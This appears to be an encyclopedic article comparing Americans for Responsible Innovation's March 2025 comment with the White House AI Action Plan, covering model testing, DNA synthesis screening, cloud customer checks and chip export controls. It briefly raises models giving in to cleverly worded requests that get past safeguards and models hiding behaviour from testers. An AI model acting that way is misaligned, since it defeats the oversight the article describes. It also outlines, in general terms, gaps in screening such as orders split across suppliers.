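# Americans for Responsible Innovation's 2025 comment on the US AI Action Plan

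## The request for comments, the organisation and the two documents

On 14 March 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy nonprofit in Washington, sent the White House a submission ("the comment") with 26 recommendations for a national plan on artificial intelligence that officials were then drafting. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) ("the Plan") on 23 July. The two documents agree on several points, including federal testing of the most capable AI models, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, faster permits for data centres and training for workers. The Plan does not cover identity checks for cloud computing customers, whistleblowers or a privacy law, and the administration took a different approach from ARI's on AI chip exports.

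### From executive order to Plan

President Trump signed Executive Order 14179 on 23 January 2025, three days after taking office. The order made it national policy to keep and extend American dominance in AI "in order to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), working with other offices, had 180 days to write an action plan for carrying out that policy.

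On 6 February, OSTP issued a request for information (RFI), a government notice that invites anyone to submit views before officials write a policy. NITRD, the federal coordination office for computing research, posted the replies on its page *Comments Received in Response to*. According to that page, OSTP wanted to know which actions deserved priority and to make sure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" would not hold back private companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favoured safeguards, was therefore writing to officials who had already said they wanted to avoid burdensome rules.

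ARI filed its comment on Friday 14 March, one day before the deadline. OSTP published the replies on 24 April, and the White House announced their publication in a press release, *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House's AI Action Plan*. After staff removed duplicates and submissions that did not answer the request, 10,068 remained. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, counted about 755 from organisations. The Plan followed on 23 July, 181 days after the order. Steakin (2025) reported for ABC News, in *Trump administration's new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation, beating China*, that David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, developed it with OSTP.

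### Who ARI is and who pays for it

Brad Carson and Eric Gastfriend founded ARI in late 2023 and launched it publicly on 6 March 2024. Carson, its president, is a former Democratic congressman who also served as Under Secretary of the Army. Gastfriend, the executive director, came from a health technology start-up. In their launch statement, *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation*, Carson and Gastfriend (2024) said ARI aimed to help policymakers build a framework that "protects the public from harm while continuing to foster innovation". They named three fields of work: present harms such as algorithmic bias, national security, and emerging risks.

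ARI was founded on the idea that the federal government already had methods for regulating dangerous industries and could adapt them to AI. Axios' *New approach to regulating AI* (2024) listed the group's first proposals. ARI wanted more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. It wanted cloud computing companies to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, as banks do, to establish who a buyer is before supplying a sensitive product. It also proposed incident databases like those used in cybersecurity, a board to oversee AI auditors like the one that oversees the auditors of public companies, and an international group of AI suppliers modelled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

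A year later, ARI's comment again asked for customer checks, incident reporting and funding, though ARI now wanted the funding for one unit of NIST, the US AI Safety Institute (AISI). ARI left out the auditing board and the suppliers group. Both would have required a new institution, which this administration would probably never have agreed to, and ARI seems to have limited its requests to what existing agencies could do.

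Critics have pressed Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) hardest on its funding. Its two founders supplied the seed funding at the launch and wrote that individuals, rather than industry, paid for ARI. Foundations have since become donors too. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, recommended $3 million over two years under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. ARI's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* lists Open Philanthropy among the donors under its new name, Coefficient Giving, along with the Omidyar Network, Inclusive Abundance Action, the founders themselves and a few others.

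Criticism of ARI began before its launch. In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, Matsakis (2023) placed it in a cluster of new policy groups, most of them with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Part of the movement counts preventing an AI catastrophe among its top priorities. Gastfriend had co-founded an effective altruism student group at Harvard. Matsakis objected that such groups share one ideological tradition, preoccupied with AI displacing humans as the most powerful beings on the planet, and that lawmakers need to hear from people outside it. In the sentence making this objection, she named two other groups but not ARI. Gastfriend told her that he was paying for the whole project himself.

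Sacks made a much harsher version of the charge in November 2025, less than four months after signing the Plan. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" backed by a billion dollars, and singled out money from Open Philanthropy. The article does not mention ARI, which is connected to the attack only because Open Philanthropy is also one of its donors. Open Philanthropy answered that it believes in technological progress and supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks. ARI answers questions about its backers in general terms, saying that it takes no money from for-profit corporations or from outside the United States and is "run fully independently of our donors".

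That rule covers ARI alone. Carson also co-founded Public First Action, a separate group that campaigns for AI safeguards and has ties to three political action committees. Anthropic, a leading AI company, gave it $20 million, and the group said it had raised $80 million in total by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The gift came after the comment and went to a different organisation, but it is relevant to anyone who relies on ARI's distance from industry, because it shows that ARI's president raises industry money elsewhere.

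The comment's text is better evidence of ARI's motives than the group's donor list, and it is a poor match for Sacks's description of ARI. ARI asked the government to speed up construction of data centres and chip factories. The fear that AI might escape human control, which critics associate with these donors, takes up one clause of the introduction, and none of the recommendations is specifically about it. The Plan has more on the subject, with a research programme on AI control under the Defense Department's research agency.

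### How ARI built the comment

ARI took its three headings from the executive order and moved national security from last place to first. Under them stand ten lettered groups.

| Heading | Group | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| National security | A. Defence against biological and cyber attack | 1–4 |
| | B. Customer checks for cloud computing | 5–7 |
| | C. Security of frontier labs | 8–9 |
| Human flourishing | D. Medical breakthroughs | 10–12 |
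| | E. Materials science | 13–14 |
| | F. Protection from exploitation | 15–17 |
| Economic competitiveness | G. Vocational training | 18–19 |
| | H. Reliable AI | 20–22 |
| | I. AI infrastructure | 23–24 |
| | J. AI talent in government | 25–26 |

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models of its time. Group C is about protecting such companies, and above all their model weights, from spies. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without having paid to train it. Export controls are rules that forbid sending listed goods or technology abroad, or require a government licence to do so. ARI's introduction lists them as a fourth area of national security, but they have no group of their own and appear in group B, as a way to make other countries check who rents computing power.

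The headings describe the contents only loosely. AISI, the agency most important to ARI's plan, appears in six recommendations under all three headings, on subjects ranging from biological weapons to fraud against the elderly. The administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

### The premises

ARI's case starts from the speed of change. Since the end of Trump's first term, it wrote, the computing power needed to train a next-generation model had grown more than 1,000-fold. A footnote gives the sum. The research firm Epoch AI had calculated growth of about 4.5 times a year for notable models, and over 4.6 years that compounds to

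4.5^4.6 ≈ 1,011.

The 4.6-year period is too long because it runs from the end of 2020 to "mid 2025", which had not yet arrived when ARI filed. About 4.15 years passed between Trump's departure in January 2021 and the date of the comment, and the same rate over that period gives growth of roughly 500-fold. The error has little effect on the argument, which depends only on a very large change within one presidential term.

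Based on this trend, ARI expected that American companies might spend over a trillion dollars in the next four years on more powerful systems, possibly including artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at a broadly human level. In the long run, it expected an economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The administration was about as bold in the introduction to the Plan, where it promised an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once". ARI and the White House agreed on how much AI would matter but differed over how much of the response should fall to government.

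ARI's other main premise is that the "most plausible catastrophic risks from AI over the next four years" lie in biology and cybersecurity. It argues that frontier models will probably be able, within a few years, to design devastating cyberattacks or synthesise deadly pathogens, and that terrorists could get access to those abilities unless someone secures them. This ranking of risks decides the order of the whole comment, but ARI gives little support for it. The footnote cites a technical paper that tests the hacking skills of AI models and *The case for targeted regulation*, an October 2024 essay by Anthropic. At that point, the biological half of the claim therefore rests on an essay from a company that sells frontier models and was arguing for a policy. ARI cites other work on biological misuse in the next sentence, but to support its call for defences, and it never compares these two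 dangers with any others.

### The tools ARI preferred

ARI wants AI to be regulated, but it asked for little regulation in its comment. It proposed using executive action, the White House's power to bring people together, and "carefully targeted regulation", and it chose measures that the executive branch could begin in 2025. Most of the recommendations would give a task or money to an existing agency: the National Institutes of Health for drug discovery, the Department of Labor for training, and the intelligence agencies for defending the labs. ARI asked the administration to back a bill or work with Congress on one in only three recommendations (5, 16 and 17).

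Where ARI wanted companies to change what they do, it proposed using federal contracts. The government is a large customer and can refuse to buy from a company that does not meet a condition, so it needs neither a new law nor a regulator to enforce one. Four recommendations take this approach. Recommendation 2 would require labs with state-of-the-art models and government contracts to demonstrate safeguards against weapons of mass destruction. Recommendation 6 would push cloud providers towards stricter customer checks. Recommendation 8 would use contracts as a fallback if frontier labs decline help with their security. Recommendation 9 would require labs that want defence work to let government experts try to break into their systems.

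A company that does not need federal business could ignore all four, a case ARI did not discuss. ARI seems to have favoured contracts for their speed, describing them as a way to act "quickly" while regulations were still being prepared.

Gastfriend explained the urgency in ARI's press release on the comment, *ARI Urges Administration to Pursue Proactive AI Agenda* (MacKenzie). He said a "hands off approach" would risk repeating the errors of social media policy, where inaction fed problems from privacy abuses to harm to young people. Carson was still making the comparison in March 2026, when he asked a Senate committee in *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (Carson, 2026) whether the country would repeat with AI the mistakes of Section 230, the law that lets online platforms moderate content without taking on a publisher's liability.

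### The Plan and its legal force

The Plan carries the names of OSTP director Michael Kratsios, Sacks, and Marco Rubio as national security adviser. It has three pillars: faster innovation, American AI infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. These are divided into 30 topics, each with paragraphs of reasoning followed by a list of "Recommended Policy Actions", most of which name a lead agency. Steakin put the total number of actions at over 90.

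Three principles apply to all the pillars: American workers should gain from AI, AI systems should be free of ideological bias, and the government must prevent the misuse and theft of advanced technology while watching for "emerging and unforeseen risks". ARI's national security agenda fits under the third principle, but nothing in its comment corresponds to the second.

The IAPP described the Plan as an advisory document without the force of law or direct authority over what federal agencies do. On the day it released the Plan, the White House also released three executive orders, which do bind agencies within the limits of presidential power. One deals with "woke AI" in government, one speeds up federal permits for data centres, and one promotes exports of American AI technology. Only the order on permits covers something ARI had requested.

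The actions in the Plan also vary in strength, with some beginning with "require" or "mandate" and others with "consider" or "explore". Several fall to agencies whose capacity was in doubt. The IAPP pointed out that NIST, on which the Plan relies heavily, had lost staff and money.

### Four grades for the comparison

A recommendation counts as *adopted* if the Plan contains an action that does what ARI asked, *partly adopted* if the Plan contains only some of what ARI asked, and *absent* if the Plan leaves it out. It counts as *contrary* if the government did the opposite, in the Plan or in a separate decision.

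The first three grades are based on the wording of the July 2025 plan. An agency may never carry out an adopted item, and officials or Congress may take up an absent one by another route. The grades also don't show where an idea came from, since other commenters and the administration itself often wanted the same thing as ARI.

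## Federal testing of AI models and defence against biological and cyber attack

Recommendations 1 to 4 and 20 to 22 deal with dangerous abilities in AI models and how the government would learn of them. Four of the seven would assign work to AISI.

### The testing institute (1 and 20)

AISI was in a weak position when Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote about it. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that a 2023 executive order by President Biden set up the institute. President Trump had since revoked that order, and observers expected the institute to turn from AI safety to speeding AI up. That probably explains why ARI presented it as a source of national security advice in recommendation 1 and as the home of a "nonpartisan research goal", trustworthy AI, in recommendation 20.

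Under recommendation 1, AISI would regularly assess how new models change the risks to the country. It would also evaluate foreign models, such as China's DeepSeek R1, to measure America's lead, and report its findings to the National Security Council and OSTP. In recommendation 20, ARI requested an unspecified sum to hire technical staff, so that the United States rather than China would lead the science of making AI reliable. Neither recommendation would have given AISI power over companies, so it could have tested an unreleased American model only if the developer provided it.

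The Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI, dropping the word "safety", and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. The Plan also gave it the job of checking Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship, which ARI had not proposed. Testing continued, and CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek, much as ARI had wanted.

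Recommendation 1 counts as adopted because the Plan is close to what ARI proposed. The White House told CAISI to lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers, and to compare American systems with those of adversaries. It also told the intelligence agencies, CAISI, the National Security Council and OSTP to work together on intelligence about foreign AI projects. The Plan sets up no similar route for findings about American models, but ARI had asked for one only "as appropriate".

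The Plan partly adopts Recommendation 20. It directs agencies, including CAISI, to prioritise recruiting leading AI researchers and gives CAISI a part in a research programme on robustness and control, but funds neither. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomed the section on evaluations but wrote that the government would need "the personnel, expertise, and authorities" to guard against the risks. The Plan partly addressed personnel and expertise but left CAISI without any authority to compel a test. Recruiting a director has also been difficult. Axios reported in May 2026 that Chris Fall had taken the post after Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, was reportedly pushed out four days into the job.

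### Contracts and the WMDP test (2)

Recommendation 2 would have made federal contracts for frontier labs depend on proof of "robust safeguards" against weapons of mass destruction. In a footnote, ARI suggested the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) as one way to check for these safeguards. The test was developed by the data company Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit.

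WMDP is a set of several thousand multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Publishing questions about how to build a weapon would be dangerous, so its makers wrote questions on related knowledge instead and call the test a proxy. Each question has four options, so a model that answers at random will score about 25%. A much higher score means that the model contains a good deal of knowledge that a weapon-maker would also need. After a developer tries to remove this knowledge, a fall in the score towards 25% is some evidence that the removal worked.

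ARI asked for proof of safeguards, but WMDP measures knowledge. A model that knows every answer would get the same score whether it consistently refused to help a terrorist or gave in to a cleverly worded request. Multiple-choice questions also don't show whether a model could coach a beginner through weeks of laboratory work. A pass mark would be hard to set because much of the knowledge is ordinary science that a useful model for biologists ought to have. A contract officer would also need a test in which experts try to word requests that get past the model's safeguards. However, ARI offered WMDP as only "one way" of putting the recommendation into practice.

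Under the Plan, agencies may buy large language models only if the developer keeps them objective and without "top-down ideological bias". The administration was willing to use purchasing power to shape how companies build AI, as ARI had proposed, but chose not to use it to address weapons risks. CAISI's evaluations cover chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but no contract depends on the results, and the Plan does not include Recommendation 2.

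### Screening orders for synthetic DNA (3)

Even if a model's safeguards fail, someone who obtains a pathogen's genetic sequence still has to turn it into a physical molecule. Commercial suppliers make DNA and RNA (nucleic acids) to order, and benchtop synthesisers make them in the customer's own laboratory. Checks on synthesis work regardless of which AI model the buyer used, if any.

The US government's policy on nucleic acid screening began with voluntary guidance in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In April 2024 the Biden administration published OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which ARI wanted the government to "maintain and strengthen".

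Suppose an unknown buyer orders a strand of 600 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, that includes part of a toxin gene. Under the 2024 framework, the supplier first establishes who the buyer is. Its software then compares the order with known sequences of concern, which are linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The Center for Health Security (2025) explains in its guide for suppliers that the software must check every window of 200 nucleotides. Some windows in this order match the toxin gene, so the supplier has to find out whether the buyer has a legitimate use for the sequence. A university toxin laboratory may well have one. If this buyer cannot show one, the supplier reports the order, and the FBI can investigate.

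ARI proposed grading the customer checks by risk, as banks do, so that trusted laboratories get through quickly and unusual orders get a closer look. It also proposed that AISI help the health department update its list of dangerous sequences as AI uncovers new ones.

ARI wrote that the framework "requires" checks on purchasers, but left out an important limit. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, recipients of federal funding for life sciences research had to buy from suppliers that complied, as a condition of that funding. A company using private money could still buy from any supplier.

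ARI's request to keep the framework was out of date within two months, when President Trump signed an executive order on biological research on 5 May 2025 that told agencies to revise or replace it. On 9 July ARI published a much more detailed paper, *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, in which Weathers (2025) argued that the old system had relied on suppliers to certify their own compliance. Weathers wanted outside testers to place disguised orders for dangerous sequences and see which suppliers caught them. He also wanted a shared database to catch buyers who split one sequence among several companies, and benchtop machines that report what they make. He asked the administration to seek a law covering buyers without federal funding. He argued that as synthesis gets cheaper, screening takes up a growing share of a supplier's costs, which puts careful firms at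 a disadvantage.

Two weeks later the Plan called for requiring all institutions with federal research funding to use suppliers with robust screening and customer checks. It called for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation" and directed OSTP to work out how suppliers could share data on suspicious customers. On enforcement, this goes beyond ARI's March comment. But the Plan doesn't include the risk tiers or give CAISI a role in updating the list, so recommendation 3 counts as partly adopted.

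The rule itself took until 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline in the May 2025 order. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes how it changes suppliers' work. Every order of 50 nucleotides or more must go through screening software that NIST has verified. The screener reports flagged orders directly to the federal authorities, the supplier reports any concern it cannot resolve, and the records stay on file for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must refuse any job not authorised by a verified screener. NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers with trial attacks, which is close to what Weathers had asked for. The health department, with the agriculture department, will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid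 Synthesis Screening*.

The penalties apply to buyers that receive federal funding. A violation can end an institution's funding immediately and bar it from receiving more for up to five years, even if only one researcher was at fault. The rule takes full effect in October 2027.

The final November rule is narrower than the Plan in one respect, because it covers only life sciences funding, while the Plan referred to all institutions with federal funding for scientific research. Weathers had warned that such a limit would leave ways around the rule. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of reporting by the journal *Science*, includes further objections. Kevin Esvelt of MIT approved of the policy but pointed out that a determined buyer could still order short pieces from several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rule covers only new benchtop machines,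 leaving those already in laboratories open to misuse. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much so quickly.

Only Congress can extend nucleic acid synthesis screening rules to privately funded buyers. In June 2026, scientists and former White House officials asked for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), and large American suppliers support a law covering the whole market. Bills are pending in both chambers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, found unusually broad support for screening from both parties and industry, but listed congressional gridlock among the main obstacles.

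### Attacks on infrastructure (4)

Recommendation 4 covered power grids and other critical infrastructure, much of it privately owned. ARI wanted the government to "invest aggressively" in finding weaknesses that the next generation of AI could exploit, as well as those that attackers can exploit today. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would work with AISI to identify new AI abilities early, so that infrastructure owners would know where to spend their own money.

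The Plan sets up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center under the Department of Homeland Security, with help from CAISI, to share threat information across infrastructure sectors. It also calls for the department to issue guidance on "AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats" and for agencies to tell companies about the AI vulnerabilities they know of.

Most of these measures protect AI systems from attackers. If someone corrupts the data behind a utility's forecasting software, the new centre can warn other utilities. ARI was mainly worried about an AI model breaking into the utility's ordinary computers with a method nobody has seen yet. A centre that circulates known threats would be too late to stop the first such attack. CAISI's evaluations of frontier models do include cyber risks and could give the early warning ARI wanted, but the Plan doesn't connect them to a survey of the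 infrastructure or fund one. The Plan partly adopts Recommendation 4.

### Reports from inside the labs (21 and 22)

Occasional government testing will miss much of what developers see in their models every day. Recommendation 21 proposed a confidential and voluntary channel through which frontier labs could tell policymakers about "dangerous or harmful behavior by AI". For cases in which a company would rather not disclose such behavior, Recommendation 22 proposed whistleblower protection for employees who report dangerous activity through proper channels, even if the activity was not clearly illegal. ARI based this proposal on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Allegations Program, which takes confidential safety reports.

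ARI named no agency to run the channel and no legal basis for protecting people who use it. An agency can open a hotline on its own, but stopping private companies from dismissing people who use it would probably require a law, and ARI did not ask for one here.

The Plan includes neither recommendation. Its section on AI incidents looks similar but serves a different purpose. It calls for NIST to help bring AI into the standards and equipment of incident response teams, and for CISA's playbooks for cyber emergencies to be revised so that security officers consult AI officials. These measures apply once a system has failed and a service is at risk. They would not apply if a lab found, during internal testing, that its new model hides what it is doing from its testers, which is the sort of finding ARI wanted officials to hear about. The Plan does encourage the sharing of information on AI vulnerabilities,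 but a flaw that lets an attacker in is different from bad behaviour by the model itself.

### From voluntary testing to binding rules

None of ARI's seven recommendations would have let the government stop a model. ControlAI, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of superintelligent AI, asked for that power in its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), submitted on the same day as ARI's comment. It proposed making AISI an independent regulator outside the Commerce Department, with commissioners from both parties. Developers would need a licence to train any model using more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. The regulator could order dangerous models shut down, and superintelligent AI would be illegal. ControlAI thought AI able to match people at every economically valuable task might be two to four years away and could kill everyone.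 If that is right, an institute that can only advise is far too weak. ARI limited its requests to what the administration might accept, and it got most of what it asked for on testing.

In May 2026, CAISI signed voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. It had also renegotiated older voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* dates to August 2024, before Trump returned to office. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model can do without them.

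ARI asked for more in a letter Carson sent to the president on 11 May, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos had raised new security fears and reports that the White House was planning to screen models before release. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) praised the idea and asked for "structured pre-deployment assurance" to replace voluntary oversight led by developers. Federal contracts would depend on a completed evaluation and approval for release, a much stricter version of recommendation 2. The government would use the Defense Production Act to make labs report on cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Carson also revived the proposal for incident reporting, pointing out that unauthorised users had got into Mythos and that a check before release does not address such access.

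*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, describes a June executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. ARI had spent a year arguing for more federal oversight, but the government introduced this oversight without publishing standards for it.

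ARI replied in August with *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, in which it complained that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria" and proposed a law instead. The law would require every large developer to publish a safety framework that meets binding federal standards, and government examiners would check both the framework and the company's conduct. It would also protect whistleblowers and make incident reports, which were voluntary in recommendation 21, compulsory. Private auditors might later share the examiners' work under federal supervision, which revives the auditing board that ARI proposed in 2024 but left out of the comment.

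Officials could also order a company to halt development or recall a model. Such an order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Anthropic's models were off the market for 19 days in June.

ARI's position had thus moved much closer to ControlAI's, though it still did not propose licences. Its rules would cover only developers that have begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations, ten times ControlAI's threshold, and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. In May, Carson had preferred to define the covered developers by spending alone, because a threshold based on a model's characteristics may soon be out of date. The August proposal keeps the computing threshold and requires the regulator to review it at fixed intervals.

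## Chip exports, cloud computing and the security of AI laboratories

Recommendations 5 to 9 cover access to American AI chips and the risk of American models being stolen. Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that export controls had helped to slow China's AI development, but that cloud computing left "a significant gap" in the controls.

A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip may still be able to rent time on one over the internet. The chip stays in its data centre, so it does not cross a border. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, concluded that its rules do not cover supplying computing power this way. It confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Until November 2026, export controls did not stop a data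 centre from renting chips to customers in countries where it would have needed a licence to ship them.

Besides Chinese AI companies, ARI was worried about foreigners who rent computing power through American intermediaries for hacking, scams, radicalisation and incitement. One copy of a model might be enough to help design a virus, but these crimes depend on large-scale inference, meaning thousands of copies of a trained model running at once. ARI said existing customer checks were often geared towards foreign customers and large training runs.

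### Where a customer check works and where it fails

Suppose a company in Shenzhen tries to rent 4,000 advanced chips for two months from an American cloud provider through a subsidiary in Singapore. If KYC checks are graded by risk, a student who rents one chip for an afternoon gives little more than a name and a means of payment. An order for 4,000 chips falls into the highest risk grade, so the provider asks who owns the subsidiary and what the chips are for. The ownership records show that the subsidiary belongs to the Shenzhen company, and the provider can refuse the order.

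The export rules of the time would not have required the provider to refuse the customer. A know-your-customer (KYC) check is of little use without a separate rule specifying which customers a provider may not serve.

The company could also avoid detection by going through an American reseller whose own paperwork is in order, or by setting up 40 shell companies that each rent 100 chips from a different provider. Splitting the order would make a large training run impractical, because chips training the same model exchange data constantly and need very fast connections, but it would hardly affect a fraud operation, where each copy of the model can target different victims independently. The check is therefore weakest against the crimes that ARI used to justify it. Providers could catch more split orders by sharing data on suspicious customers, as Weathers later proposed for DNA suppliers,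 but ARI did not suggest that here.

### The Remote Access Security Act (5)

ARI proposed filling this legal gap with the Remote Access Security Act. The version it cited had lapsed with the previous Congress, and a new one followed on 7 April 2025. The text and the House debate are in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill adds "remote access" to the 2018 export control law, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, if the commerce secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

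The Act would allow Commerce to require licences for rentals, but would not itself impose a licence or oblige a provider to check anyone. Because the definition includes negligent access, Commerce could probably write rules that penalise a provider for not checking. The bill covers any foreign person, although Representative Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told the House that it dealt with people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. The broader coverage suits ARI's concern about scammers, who could be anywhere. American resellers are a harder case, because the provider's direct customer is then not foreign.

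The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 51 votes to 0, and the House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had a companion bill from December 2025. PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed it there in August 2026. By then, two House members, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, had introduced a milder Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to the news agency IANS in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), but this helps only if the provider has already noticed something.

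The Plan contains nothing on the Act or on remote access, so recommendation 5 is absent.

### Contracts with cloud providers (6)

Recommendation 6 would have used federal contracts to get cloud providers to run stricter checks on anyone seeking large amounts of American inference capacity. ARI also proposed using federal contracts for weapons safeguards.

The largest cloud companies do a lot of business with the government, so this could have affected them fairly quickly. But customers they turned away could have gone to smaller providers with no federal contracts.

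The Plan also omits Recommendation 6. It does call for the Defense Department to make agreements with cloud providers, but their purpose is to secure priority access to computing power in a national emergency.

### The AI Diffusion Framework (7)

In Recommendation 7, Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the Trump administration to "maintain and strengthen" the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration had issued a week before leaving office. The Framework sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could obtain advanced chips with few limits. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, could get almost none. Every other country, including India, Israel and Poland, had a cap on how many chips it could import.

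The Framework exempted small purchases of up to 26.9 million total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power that reflects both the number of chips and how powerful they are. The White House estimated that this limit equaled roughly 1,700 advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

Data centre companies could apply for a special status that let them build on a larger scale. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that American companies and those from certain allied countries could get a single authorisation for data centres around the world. Companies from the middle group needed authorisation for specified locations. Neither authorisation covered arms-embargoed countries. Holders had to meet baseline security obligations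 from January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

ARI wanted a country's supply of chips to depend on whether its cloud companies carried out basic know-your-customer (KYC) checks. For example, a country in the middle group that is home to large online fraud operations could import more chips if its government made cloud companies identify their customers, and fewer if it did not. The US government cannot easily police foreign cloud companies, but it can control the supply of chips they need.

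ARI described this as "slightly adjusting" the Framework, which understates the change. The Commerce Department would have had to judge the laws of more than a hundred countries and how well each enforced them. The limits would also have applied to every chip buyer in a country, including its universities and hospitals, because of a few careless cloud companies.

The Framework had many opponents even without this addition. They mainly argued that it rationed chips to friendly countries, which could buy from China instead as Chinese chips improved. American companies would then lose sales, and the United States would lose the leverage on which the controls depend. Opponents also objected to the paperwork of a worldwide licensing system. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) still accepts that export controls are an important tool for national security.

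In May 2025, days before companies generally had to start complying, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the Framework. It said the Framework burdened companies and harmed relations with the dozens of countries placed in a second tier. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that industry and allied governments had protested. Commerce promised a replacement but had not decided what it would be. In the January 2026 debate, Representative Amo, a Democrat, called the Framework imperfect but complained that its repeal left no "clear or consistent safeguards" against remote access to American chips.

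Recommendation 7 counts as contrary because the government had dropped the Framework two months before the Plan came out, and the Plan did not restore it.

### What the Plan chose instead

The White House supported export controls at least as strongly as ARI did. It called denying adversaries access to advanced computing power a matter of "geostrategic competition and national security". But its measures track the physical chips, so they can miss someone who rents a chip remotely.

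The Plan tells Commerce, OSTP and the National Security Council to "explore" location verification, which would show whether a chip is in a country where it should not be. One method relies on timing. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer within 20 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 3,000 km away:

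300,000 km/s × 0.020 s ÷ 2 = 3,000 km.

A chip smuggled from Frankfurt to Shenzhen could no longer respond to a server in Frankfurt in time. But the method would not detect a Shenzhen company that rents chips abroad, because those chips are where they are supposed to be.

The Plan also calls for Commerce to work with the intelligence agencies to find out where chips are being diverted. Commerce could then expand end-use monitoring, particularly in high-risk countries where BIS has no export control officer. This monitoring checks after a sale that the buyer still has the goods and is using them as promised. The Plan would also extend controls from the major systems used to make chips to their component sub-systems, many of which neither the United States nor its allies control.

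The administration wanted allies to adopt its export controls and not sell China anything that American companies are barred from selling there. If they refuse, the Plan suggests using secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. ARI's recommendation 7 would also use American economic power to change other countries' rules, but ARI wanted those countries to check cloud customers.

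The Plan offers cooperating countries the "full AI technology stack", from chips to finished applications. The Commerce Department would collect proposals from groups of companies and help arrange the deals. The reasoning, which is close to the case against the Framework, is that a country that cannot get American technology will turn to America's rivals. The deals must meet "U.S.-approved security requirements". The Plan does not specify them, but customer checks by cloud companies would fit well among them.

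### Chip sales to China

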